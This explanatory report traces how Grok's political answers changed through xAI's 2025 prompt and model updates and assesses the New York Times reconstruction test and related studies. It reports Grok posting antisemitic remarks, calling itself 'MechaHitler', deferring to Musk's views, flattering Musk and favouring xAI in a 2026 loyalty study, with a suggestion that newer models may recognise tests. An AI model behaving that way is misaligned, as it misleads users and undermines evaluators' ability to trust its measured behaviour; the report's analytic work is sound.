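# How Grok's political answers changed across its 2025 updates, and how well the change was measured

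## What Grok is and what was changed in 2025

Grok is an AI chatbot, like ChatGPT and Gemini, made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI launched it in November 2023. Czopek wrote in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that Musk saw it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. xAI changed Grok repeatedly during 2025, sometimes soon after Musk had publicly complained about a political answer. Journalists and researchers put the same political questions to different versions and found that many of the answers had moved to the right.

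The company was called xAI throughout the events of 2025 but has since changed its name. Musk announced the latest change in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

People can use Grok in several ways. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, a user tags @grok in a post and Grok replies in public. Czopek reports that these replies are usually shorter than 450 characters. Grok also has a website and phone apps, where conversations are private. Developers use the API, which lets their own programs send questions to Grok and receive answers. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) place developers and businesses under a separate agreement from ordinary users. A question sent through the API may reach Grok without the instructions and search tools that xAI adds to the consumer product, so the same question can get a different answer through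 the API.

### What goes into an answer

The core of the product is the model, the trained network that produces the text. Grok 3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025) are different models. To change a model's politics, a company has to retrain it or train it further. The Axios article *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* lists the main ways to do this. A company can choose different training data, which the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury told Axios would be "fairly expensive". It can also adjust the model after the initial training by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or use a large model to train a smaller one with a different slant.

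The system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain English that xAI places before every conversation, is far easier to change. The model receives the instructions followed by the user's question as one long text and produces a continuation, so an edit to the instructions takes effect with the next answer. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that a new prompt can alter a chatbot's behavior quickly, without a full update.

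A system prompt can be changed quickly, but it gives poor control because a language model does not carry out instructions as a conventional program does. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). A line that permits one kind of statement can therefore lead to others that its author did not intend.

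Grok can also search the web and X while it prepares an answer and use what it finds, so its answers can change overnight without any action by xAI. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about such changes, quoted the company's description of one case from July. Users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet, found a viral joke about an earlier scandal, and gave the name "MechaHitler". In another case that xAI described, users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a subject, and the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said about it. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, nothing in the official system prompt called for that. The behavior came from elsewhere in the product, so someone reading only the prompt would not have predicted it.

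### What xAI said it was aiming for

xAI has described Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and as "maximally truth-seeking", phrases that The Decoder quoted in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The promise of neutrality is nearly as old as the chatbot. In December 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave Grok a political quiz on which it came out left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT, and Musk replied that the company would act at once to bring it closer to neutral.

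Musk has also described the goal in less neutral terms, advertising Grok as the most "based" chatbot. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* interprets this as the chatbot least compromised by liberal dogma. When Grok's answers disappointed him, Musk called it too "woke". FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), quoting the New York Times, reports that he wrote in a July 2025 post that he was "working on fixing" this.

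A shift in Grok's answers can therefore look quite different depending on whether it is compared with neutrality or with Musk's own opinions. If Grok began left of center, a move to the right might bring it closer to neutrality, at least until it passed the middle, and might also bring it closer to Musk's opinions. Finding that the answers "moved right" is not enough to judge whether xAI kept its promise, because that depends on where the answers started and where they stopped.

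Neutrality and truth-seeking can also conflict. In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR noted that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk nevertheless accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". An answer that treated the two sides alike would have looked more neutral on a political scale but been less accurate.

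### The changes, by date

xAI was already editing Grok's politics by prompt in February 2025. Users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company reversed the edit, as Czopek recounted. At that time xAI published no official copy of the prompt, and outsiders depended on what the chatbot itself would reveal.

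For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered posts about baseball salaries and television with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk has often promoted. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt for the X reply bot, but never said who had made the change. It promised to review edits more strictly, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

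The later comparisons rely mostly on the prompts that followed. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) gives the fullest wording of the prompts from early July.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Wording or part affected | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | An unapproved edit makes Grok raise "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Prompt of the X reply bot | Platformer |
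| 16 May | A new prompt, now public, warns Grok against automatic deference to mainstream authority or media | "truth-seeking and neutrality" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| June | Musk complains about the answer on political violence and promises to change Grok | A complaint, with no known change of prompt | NPR |
| 6 July | xAI adds instructions on media bias and on controversial claims | "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased"; "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | The Verge |
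| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic remarks; xAI withdraws the second of those instructions | "politically incorrect" line removed | NPR |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 | New model | Czopek |
| 11 July | xAI instructs Grok to be more independent | "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | The Decoder |
| 15 July | xAI brings back the permission to be politically incorrect | "politically incorrect" line restored | The Decoder |

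The table simplifies several of these changes, including the one in early July. Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", but the new lines did not appear in the public prompt until 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday. (Hansen dates the change to Monday.) The Verge found that, in between, Grok had already repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood and blamed cuts by Trump and Musk for deaths in the Texas floods. Musk is unlikely to have asked for the second answer. xAI may have made changes that it did not publish, a possibility The Verge raised, or Grok's replies may simply have varied a good deal from one to the next.

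The cause of the antisemitic posts of 8 July is also in dispute. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and many reports traced this to the new permission to be politically incorrect. xAI gave a different explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company wrote that an update to the code around the X bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the harmful lines. One of these lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. On this account, Grok was picking up extremism from the users around it. The two explanations are compatible, since both sets of instructions could have been active at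 once. But if xAI's explanation is right, asking Grok survey questions in an empty conversation might not reproduce the behavior, because there is no extremist thread for it to imitate.

Published accounts of Grok's prompts on 11 July appear to conflict. In the table's account, the permission to be politically incorrect returned on 15 July, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quoted revised prompts, issued with the apology, that still contained the permission and now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI was most likely using more than one prompt, so "the prompt of 11 July" could refer to the instructions for different products. xAI describes its public collection as covering both the chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. The Decoder also reported that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's instructions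 while Grok 4's contained it.

The same caution applies to 15 July, when xAI added a requirement, which Willison copied from the public files, that responses come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI put the fix for the surname problem in a separate file. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the update seemed to remove the permission to be politically incorrect. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quoted the permission as part of the prompt, and The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* said it was briefly removed and then re-added. The better-supported reading is that the line was back by mid-July, alongside an instruction meant to stop Grok from basing its answers on Musk's opinions. Those two edits do not obviously push Grok's answers in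 the same political direction.

Musk also promised a larger change that would take longer, which was to retrain Grok on rewritten data. In June he announced that xAI would use a coming model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, and Axios noted that the suggestions included Holocaust denial. If this retraining happened, its effects would not be visible in any prompt file. They would appear in a later model's answers, mixed with the effects of everything else that was new in that model.

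### How outsiders could compare versions

In this report, drift means any change over time in a product's answers to the same questions, whatever the cause, intended or not. For example, Grok's answer on immigration could drift because xAI rewrote a line of the prompt or because a search returned different results.

Observing drift requires at least two measurements made in the same way. A snapshot test measures a model at a single time, so it can show whether Grok is to the left or right of another chatbot, but not whether Grok has moved. Two snapshot tests by different teams cannot be compared as a before and after if the teams used different questions or scored the answers differently.

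Few people test a chatbot before they have a reason to, and by the time they do, the old version has usually gone. Grok's published system prompts offered a partial solution. GitHub keeps earlier texts with the dates of their changes, so a tester in August could send the prompt of 16 May to a Grok model through the API, ask a political question, and then repeat the test with the prompt of 11 July. Giving an available model an earlier system prompt creates a reconstructed version, which approximates an earlier Grok. The New York Times used this method to test Grok on 41 political questions. If the model stays the same, a difference between the two sets of answers must come from the prompt or from random variation in the model's replies, and asking each question repeatedly can help to tell these apart.

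*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect political bias in language models, also used the same files. Its researchers had relied on short prompts they wrote themselves. To see whether their method worked on a real product, they took Grok 4's prompt from the repository and wrote a second version slanted toward a conservative Christian worldview. According to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public as of May 2025.

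Publication was also supposed to discourage hidden edits. The AI Futures Project argued in *Make The Prompt Public* that a company with a public prompt could not insert something like the South Africa instruction without everyone knowing. This holds only if the public copy matches the one in use. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated its repository by hand, and that the published history never included the line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI itself considered a main cause of Grok's behavior on 8 July. A tester who rebuilt that day's Grok from the public files would therefore have left that line out.

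## The New York Times test: 41 questions put to reconstructed versions

The New York Times published "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image", its analysis of Grok's politics, in early September 2025. Kate Conger, a Times technology reporter, discussed the story in WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), which described it as a study of thousands of answers. The reporters rebuilt earlier versions of Grok from xAI's old system prompts to measure changes that had already happened.

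### Procedure

The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, which runs large opinion surveys. FlowingData describes the source as an ideology survey, which places people on a political scale based on their answers. Using an existing survey gave the reporters less room to tilt the result through wording. But survey questions do not much resemble the ones people ask Grok on X, which are usually about a particular post or news story.

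The reporters put each question to Grok through the API under system prompts from several dates, according to The Decoder, which gives the fullest account. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that they asked the questions repeatedly, which matters because the replies vary at random even under a single prompt.

The test compares Grok's answers to the same question across versions, which is a strength of the design. If Grok always answers a question about abortion from the left, that question adds nothing to the measured drift, however far left the answer is. A tester can also question all the rebuilt versions within a few days of each other, so news from the intervening months does not get mixed up with the effect of the prompts.

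The published accounts leave out several details needed to interpret the results, including which model the reporters tested. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so the prompts from May and early July date from the time of Grok 3, and those from 11 and 15 July from the time of Grok 4. If the reporters sent every prompt to Grok 4, they isolated the effect of the wording, but nobody could have used their "May" version in May. If they paired each prompt with the model in use at the time, they came closer to what users saw, but any difference between 6 July and 11 July would reflect both new instructions and a new model. The Decoder mentions only the prompts as varying, which makes it somewhat more likely that the reporters used a single model.

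It is also unclear whether the reporters used xAI's published prompts for the chat assistant or those for the @grok bot on X. The Decoder says the findings are about the public version on X, which suggests the reporters used the bot's prompt. If they worked only from the public files, their early July version lacked the line that Willison found missing from those files.

The accounts also do not explain how the reporters scored the answers. Scoring was mechanical if Grok had to pick from a fixed list of responses, as survey questions often require. If Grok replied in its own words, a person or another language model had to decide how far left or right each reply was, and two judges might disagree. Replies that take no position are also hard to score. With the May prompt, for instance, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent. If a scorer puts a refusal at the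 middle of the scale, a later version that answers from the right will appear to have moved, when it may only have become more willing to answer.

### How many answers per question

The number of runs per question is missing too, but it can be roughly estimated. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) also gives the number of responses as "thousands". The Decoder mentions prompts or answers from five dates (16 May and 6, 8, 11 and 15 July) and a version without a prompt. Six versions and 41 questions make 246 combinations. If the reporters spread their questions evenly, 2,000 answers would be about eight per combination and 5,000 about 20. The real figures could be lower, because the thousands may include answers to questions outside the survey.

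Eight answers per prompt give a much noisier measurement than 20. Suppose Grok picks the conservative option half the time under each of two prompts, so nothing has really changed. With eight answers per prompt, the two measured shares will still differ by 25 percentage points or more in about 45 percent of comparisons. With 20, that happens in about 15 percent. So a tester with eight answers per prompt can be confident only about large changes on any single question, though averaging over many questions helps.

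### Results by date

According to heise, Grok's answers became increasingly conservative from May onward, except for a few days in July. An update just after the antisemitic posts early that month moved the answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed this a few days later. The timing fits the prompt history, in which xAI withdrew Grok's permission to be politically incorrect on 8 July and issued new instructions on 11 July.

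Most accounts repeat the aggregate result for 11 July, which FlowingData quotes in the newspaper's own words. By that date, xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy. The answers "had moved to the left" on about a third of the questions, most of them about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That means the answers to at least 21 of the 41 questions moved right and about 14 moved left, so as many as six may not have changed.

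Accounts of what happened after 11 July differ. The Decoder describes another reversal on 15 July, when xAI restored the prompt line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes moved Grok closer to neutrality. Both could be true, since the restored line may have had less effect than the rest of the new prompt, but neither gives a count of answers for 15 July.

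| Version | Reported direction of the answers | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Earliest version with a reported answer | The Decoder |
| 6 July | More conservative than in May | heise |
| Just after the antisemitic posts | Marked swing to the left | heise |
| 11 July | More than half of the questions to the right, about a third to the left | FlowingData |
| 15 July and later | Closer to neutrality, with no count given | Digital Watch |

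The swing to the left and back is in some ways better evidence than the count for 11 July. A single difference between two versions might be a fluke of the answers the model happened to give. Chance is a weaker explanation for answers that move right when xAI adds an instruction, left when xAI withdraws it, and right again with the next set of instructions. How much weaker depends on the size of the swing. heise calls the swing significant, but in a translated news report that doesn't necessarily mean anyone ran a statistical test.

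The swing also makes the count for 11 July harder to interpret, because the accounts do not state what the reporters compared that version with. For example, if Grok's answers to a question scored 0 in May, −4 on 8 July and −1 on 11 July, on an invented scale where negative numbers are to the left, the 11 July answer would be a move left from May but a move right from 8 July. heise describes the overall trend from May, which is the natural starting point for a story about several months of changes. But if the reporters used the 8 July version, part of the "rightward" movement was a return to where Grok had been a few days earlier.

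### The social questions

Most readers of the story concluded that Musk's company had pushed Grok to the right on the economy and had less success on social issues. Some accounts report only that the social answers were on the left, while others report that they moved further left. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on subjects like abortion and discrimination, eWeek that social answers often stay to the left, and Digital Watch that some of them remained left-leaning. According to the passage that FlowingData quotes, the social answers were further left in July than before. heise also reports that they became more left-wing, and adds that the gap between subjects grew.

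The wording FlowingData quotes is the better guide, because it is the newspaper's own and heise independently describes the same movement. The three other accounts correctly place the social answers on the left, but "still" and "remained" suggest that xAI's updates did not change those answers. If the social answers moved left, either the updates had the opposite effect to the one Musk presumably wanted, or some of the movement was chance.

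The Times took the leftward movement as a sign of the limits that Musk faces in altering Grok's behavior. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whom the paper interviewed, made a similar point. eWeek quotes Kambhampati as saying "It's not that easy to control" and as noting that Grok criticizes Musk every day. (Some of eWeek's other details are less reliable. It has a rogue employee taking the blame for the July scandal, for example, which was xAI's explanation for earlier incidents.)

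Another possible explanation is that Grok's answers may match the kind of speaker its instructions suggest, perhaps a libertarian. The published instructions call for distrusting the media, being independent and saying politically incorrect things, but not for favoring lower taxes or opposing abortion. Because libertarians want less government in both the economy and private decisions, the same prompt could move economic answers right and abortion answers left. This explanation fits the answers on discrimination less well, since many libertarians oppose laws against private discrimination, and testing it would require the individual answers.

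The count for 11 July also leaves out each answer's position before and after the change. A move toward neutral, from −3 to −1, counts the same as a move away from neutral, from +1 to +3. So the count supports the claim that xAI's prompts changed Grok's politics, but it cannot by itself show that xAI broke its promise of neutrality.

### The version without a system prompt

The reporters also compared the public Grok with "Unprompted Grok", a separate product for businesses that, according to The Decoder, runs without the editorial instructions xAI gives the public version. Unprompted Grok gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices.

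The comparison supports part of that conclusion. If the business and public versions used the same model, training cannot explain the difference between them, so something in the prompt must have made the answers less neutral. This comparison is also cleaner than the one between dates, because it does not depend on how accurately anyone reconstructed the May version of Grok. However, the accounts do not confirm that the two versions used the same model.

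It is less clear which part of the prompt was responsible. A consumer chatbot's system prompt also covers things like tone, length and the use of search tools, and running the model without a prompt removes all of these instructions at once. An instruction to be brief could make answers sound more one-sided because it leaves less room for qualifications. To attribute the difference to the political instructions, a tester would need to delete only those lines. A difference in answers also can't show what xAI intended, because a prompt can have effects its author did not want, as the answers that moved left suggest. The evidence for intent comes from Musk's public promises to fix particular answers and from the wording of the instructions.

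The business version of Grok was much more neutral than the public one and resembled ChatGPT and Gemini, but eWeek reports that the Times also cited studies in which most major chatbots, including those two, lean left on political questions. Researchers attribute the lean to training data that reflects a global perspective and to the practice of rewarding "kind and fair" responses. Perhaps ChatGPT and Gemini come out near the center on NORC's questions even though they lean left elsewhere, or perhaps "neutral" meant that the answers avoided strong positions, whichever side they favored. Either way, the business version, which had no prompt, is a useful reference point for the effect of xAI's instructions, but it does not mark the political center.

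The published accounts give only an overall comparison of the public Grok with the business version, and a breakdown by subject would have been more informative. If the public version was to the right of the business version on the economy but to its left on abortion, the prompt was moving answers on the two subjects in opposite directions, as heise's remark about a growing gap suggests. If it was to the right on both, something other than the prompt would have to explain the leftward movement on social issues.

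### A sign test on the counts

Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions and left on about a third. The calculation below illustrates how strong this evidence of a rightward shift is, and was not part of the newspaper's analysis. It applies the sign test, a simple method for before-and-after data that uses only the direction of each change, not its size.

The p-value calculation assumes that the updates had no overall tendency, so that any answer that changed was as likely to move left as right. The number of rightward moves would then behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. A two-sided p-value counts lopsided results in both directions, since a large majority of leftward moves would have been just as surprising. Researchers often treat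 a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the assumption, but that cutoff is only a convention.

The lowest count that fits "more than half" of the 41 questions is 21 moving right, with 14 moving left. A sign test drops the other six, which moved in neither direction, and treats the remaining 35 as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly k heads in n tosses is C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. Summing this for 21 to 35 heads in 35 tosses gives about 0.155, and doubling it to include equally uneven splits to the left gives a p-value of about 0.31. If the updates had no overall tendency to move answers left or right, a split at least this uneven would occur almost a third of the time.

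If every question moved, with 27 going right and 14 left, the p-value falls to about 0.06. If "about a third" meant 13 questions, the split could be as wide as 28 to 13, with a p-value of about 0.03. But the newspaper would probably have described 27 or 28 of 41 questions as "about two-thirds", so the number that moved right was more likely in the low twenties. A count in that range is not strong evidence of a general move to the right.

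This does not refute the Times's finding, because the sign test counts only the direction of each change and treats a slight change of emphasis the same as a complete reversal. Suppose the 21 rightward moves averaged 4 points on some scale and the 14 leftward moves averaged 1 point. The rightward moves would total 84 points and the leftward moves 14, so Grok's average answer would have shifted clearly to the right, but the sign test would still give a p-value of 0.31.

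The test also doesn't use the repeated runs. For example, Grok might choose the conservative answer to one question in 2 of 20 runs with the May prompt and in 18 of 20 with the July prompt. If the two prompts had the same effect, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million tries. One such question would be enough to show that the prompts' effects differ, whatever happened on the other 40.

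*Don't Change My View* showed that repeated runs can detect a change with very few questions. Its test on Grok 4 used five questions designed to bring out a person's political, social and religious outlook. The researchers collected several answers to each question under two prompts and used a language model to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the lists for each prompt and measured how similar the two averages were. To see whether the similarity was lower than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the answers to each question between the two groups and measured again. The method detected a change in all 37 comparisons between the real Grok 4 prompt and a version slanted toward conservative Christianity, and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons of the prompt with itself.

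That method has the opposite weakness to the sign test. It can show that the answers changed but not whether they moved left or right, and the researchers note that even typing errors in a prompt can produce a detectable difference. For each question, a reader of the Times analysis would want to know whether the change was larger than the ordinary variation between runs, as well as its direction and size.

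Another reason the sign test cannot overturn the result is that the Times's statement was about 41 particular questions. The test's coin-tossing assumption is useful for generalizing from a sample of questions to political questions at large. If the reporters measured each of the 41 accurately, then more than half did move right, regardless of the sign test's result.

The count is an unreliable basis for saying that Grok moved right in general. Its answers moved in different directions on different subjects, so the count depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the survey contains. In an extreme case, every answer on the government and the economy would move right and every answer on social questions would move left. A survey with 27 government and economy questions and 14 social questions would then show 27 of the 41 answers moving right. If those numbers were swapped, the same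 chatbot with the same prompts would appear to have moved left.

The pattern by subject may be stronger evidence than the overall majority. The accounts give no exact figures, but suppose that 17 of the 21 rightward moves were on the government or the economy, and that 10 of the 14 leftward moves were on social issues. If direction were unrelated to subject, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. That figure is somewhat too low, because questions on the same subject are not independent. An instruction that changes Grok's answer on one kind of government spending will probably change its answer on another. The sign test has the same problem, so the 41 questions may amount to many fewer separate pieces of evidence. The analysis still gives better support to the claim that Grok moved right on the economy and government than to the claim that it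 moved right overall.

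## Single answers that changed after Musk complained

News coverage of Grok's changes relied heavily on a few individual answers, which are easier to connect to Musk than totals from 41 questions. In two of the best-known cases, Musk complained publicly about an answer and indicated that he would change it. The evidence varies in quality because some answers came from the live chatbot and others from versions that the Times reconstructed.

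### The greatest threat to Western civilization

On 10 July 2025, the day after xAI released Grok 4, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest current threat to Western civilization and explain how to mitigate it. Grok answered "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation" (Latin Times, 2025). It cited the World Economic Forum's risk report and government threat assessments, and its remedies included regulating social media and AI platforms. Musk wrote, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning."

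eWeek reported that by the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates instead. Musk often talks about this, and WBUR connected the new answer to his support for the "pro-birther movement".

xAI could hardly have retrained the model overnight. If the company caused the change, it probably edited the system prompt or some other part of the product. A new prompt did appear on 11 July, but the lines that news reports quoted from it do not mention birth rates. Its warning against blindly trusting secondary sources might have undermined the first answer, which relied on such sources, but it does not explain why Grok settled on fertility. Grok 4 was also searching for Musk's opinions on some questions that week, so it may have found his posts about birth rates without any edit aimed at this question.

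### Political violence since 2016

The dispute over political violence began on 17 June 2025, when an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok said the right had been, but it qualified this answer more than most summaries suggest. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok* (2025) quotes Grok as adding that left-wing violence was rising and often targeted property, and that "biases in reporting may skew perceptions". Musk called the answer "objectively false" and wrote "Working on it."

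Nineteen days later, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. According to The Decoder, when the Times asked Grok the question under that prompt, Grok replied that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". The instruction closely resembles Musk's complaint about "parroting legacy media". But it applied to every subject, so the new answer could be a side effect of a general change rather than a correction to this question.

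The live chatbot blamed the right in June, but the Times's reconstruction of Grok had refused to choose a side under the 16 May prompt. There is no known change to the prompt between 16 May and 17 June. The live chatbot may have used search results that the reconstruction lacked, or the replies may have varied from one run to the next. Among the reconstructed replies alone, the change was from refusing to choose a side to blaming the left. The claim that Grok switched from blaming the right to blaming the left compares a live reply with a reconstructed one.

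The July answer also conflicts with figures Grok gave in a follow-up reply in June. That reply attributed 267 incidents and 91 deaths to the right, and 66 incidents and 19 deaths to the left. By those figures, the right was responsible for about four times as many incidents. A definition of violence that included property damage during protests might produce a different ranking, but The Decoder quotes no data behind the July answer.

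### Genders, a slur and climate change

The Decoder reports that Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that science recognizes only two. xAI released Grok 4 between the two dates. The difference between these answers probably exaggerates the overall change since May, because the 8 July answer may come from the unusually left-leaning version that followed the antisemitic posts. An answer from May would be a better starting point, but the published accounts don't include one.

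Jackson (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Criticised for Antisemitism Rhetoric and Disability Slur*, compared two answers about the "R-word", a slur against people with disabilities. On 21 June Grok said the word "remains widely offensive" and was largely unacceptable in mainstream settings. After the July update it called the word "acceptable" on X outside harassment or abuse. The tone changed, but the first answer is about mainstream settings and the second is about X, where the rules may be looser. Without the exact questions, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the update.

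Jackson also found that, when asked about Jewish executives in the media, Grok described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic in June but criticized Jewish executives for "overrepresentation" in film and television in July. These answers contradict each other more directly than the two about the slur.

The reports on climate change do not provide a true before-and-after comparison. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a May 2025 test in which Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. Grok acknowledged the findings of US science agencies but set them against the arguments of people who play down the risk. ChatGPT and Gemini answered yes when a reporter asked the same question.

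Dessler, who has tested AI models for years, said that earlier versions of Grok had answered differently. That experience gives the claim some weight, but the article quotes no earlier answer. It does quote Grok's explanation that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral". This adds little evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable memory of how its developers changed it.

### Moving right and moving toward Musk

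A move to the right can also be a move toward Musk's opinions, because he agrees with conservatives on many subjects. In June 2025 he posted that "The far left is murderously violent", and three weeks later Grok's July answer on violence moved both to the right and toward his position. That change is not enough to tell whether xAI wanted Grok to be more conservative in general or to agree with its owner.

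| Subject | Change in Grok's answers | Move to the right? | Move toward Musk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to Western civilization | Misinformation, then low fertility | Partly, since some conservatives share the concern | Yes, toward one of his favorite subjects |
| Political violence | Refusal in May, right blamed in June, left blamed in July | Yes | Yes, toward his June post |
| Number of genders | Potentially infinite, then two | Yes | The Decoder cites no complaint from him |
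| The slur | Widely offensive, then acceptable on X | Yes, in Jackson's reading | Jackson cites no statement from him |
| Climate change | No earlier answer published | To the right of ChatGPT and Gemini | Unclear, since his record is mixed |

Fertility is the most useful subject in the table because it is an unusual choice. A chatbot that had become more conservative in general might have named immigration or government debt. eWeek notes that the fertility answer also appeals to conservatives who want higher birth rates, so it does not completely separate a shift toward Musk's views from a general conservative shift, though it fits Musk better than it fits conservatives as a group.

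Questions on which Musk and most conservatives disagree would separate the two more clearly. Musk had fought publicly with Donald Trump over the president's budget bill (The Daily Beast, *Musk Is Already Raging at His 'Idiotic' New-and-Improved AI Chatbot*, 2025). If Grok became more favorable to the bill, it would be moving toward Trump and away from Musk. If it became more critical, the reasons would matter, because many liberals opposed the bill too.

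A tester could score Grok's agreement with Musk using only public statements he made before the release of the version being tested. For each question, the tester would write down in advance Musk's position and, using an opinion poll, the usual conservative one. Each version would answer every question many times, and a judge who did not know which version had written a reply would compare it with both positions. Suppose that, on questions where the two positions differ, agreement with Musk rose from 30 to 60 percent while agreement with conservatives stayed at 40 percent. That would be evidence of a move toward Musk in particular. Testing another chatbot at the same times would show whether news events had produced a similar change elsewhere.

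Musk's position is not always clear. The Daily Beast notes that he had at different times named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the greatest threats to Western civilization. If a tester accepts any of these, Grok is more likely to match him by chance. If Grok chose at random from ten answers that included all three, it would match him 30 percent of the time. The tester can allow for this by checking how often the earlier version matched the same list.

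*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3, also reports a trend that matches Musk's public statements. But Grok can also flatter Musk in ways that have no obvious place on a left–right scale. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes it praising his intellect and ranking his fitness above that of the basketball player LeBron James.

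In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) measured a related kind of favoritism, that of AI models toward the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favorable the replies were. The analysis adjusted for how damaging each story was and how positive each model generally was, so a model that was equally positive about every company would not count as biased toward its maker.

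The partiality score runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no special treatment. xAI's models scored highest, at 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's (0.082), Anthropic's (0.047) and OpenAI's (0.036). The researchers found no significant effect for Google's, Meta's or Alibaba's models. In one example, they gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts and asked how a user should change their dealings with xAI. It replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency.

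This study tested models available in 2026, so it cannot show whether Grok became more loyal during 2025. It also measures how Grok treats the company rather than whether it agrees with Musk's opinions. At each of the four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest this might be a real improvement, a coincidence, or a sign that newer models are better at recognizing when they are being tested.

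### What a pair of answers can prove

A single pair of answers can be good evidence of a targeted correction if the new answer would otherwise be very unlikely. Suppose an unedited Grok would name low fertility as the greatest threat in 1 of 100 replies, and a Grok edited to satisfy Musk would do so in 50 of 100. That answer would be 50 times as likely with the edit as without it. A change from "misinformation" to another common answer, such as climate change, would be much weaker evidence, because replies to an open question like this vary anyway.

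The clearest targeted correction, in February 2025, did not involve a complaint from Musk. Grok had told users that Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty. After the correction, it replied, "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice", according to Deccan Herald. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's engineering chief, called the original response a "really terrible and bad failure" and confirmed that the company had patched it. The correction replaced an answer with a refusal, so it does not show a move to the right.

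People noticed and published these pairs of answers because they differed, so single pairs cannot show how often Grok's answers changed. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand estimated that users on X made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, in about six months of 2025. Those requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots, which implies a total of about 18 million. Among that many interactions, a few striking examples could appear even without any systematic change.

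Suppose someone asks an unchanged chatbot the same 1,000 political questions twice, and 50 of the answers (5 percent) differ by chance. If half of those moved right, a reporter could choose from 25 examples of an apparent rightward shift.

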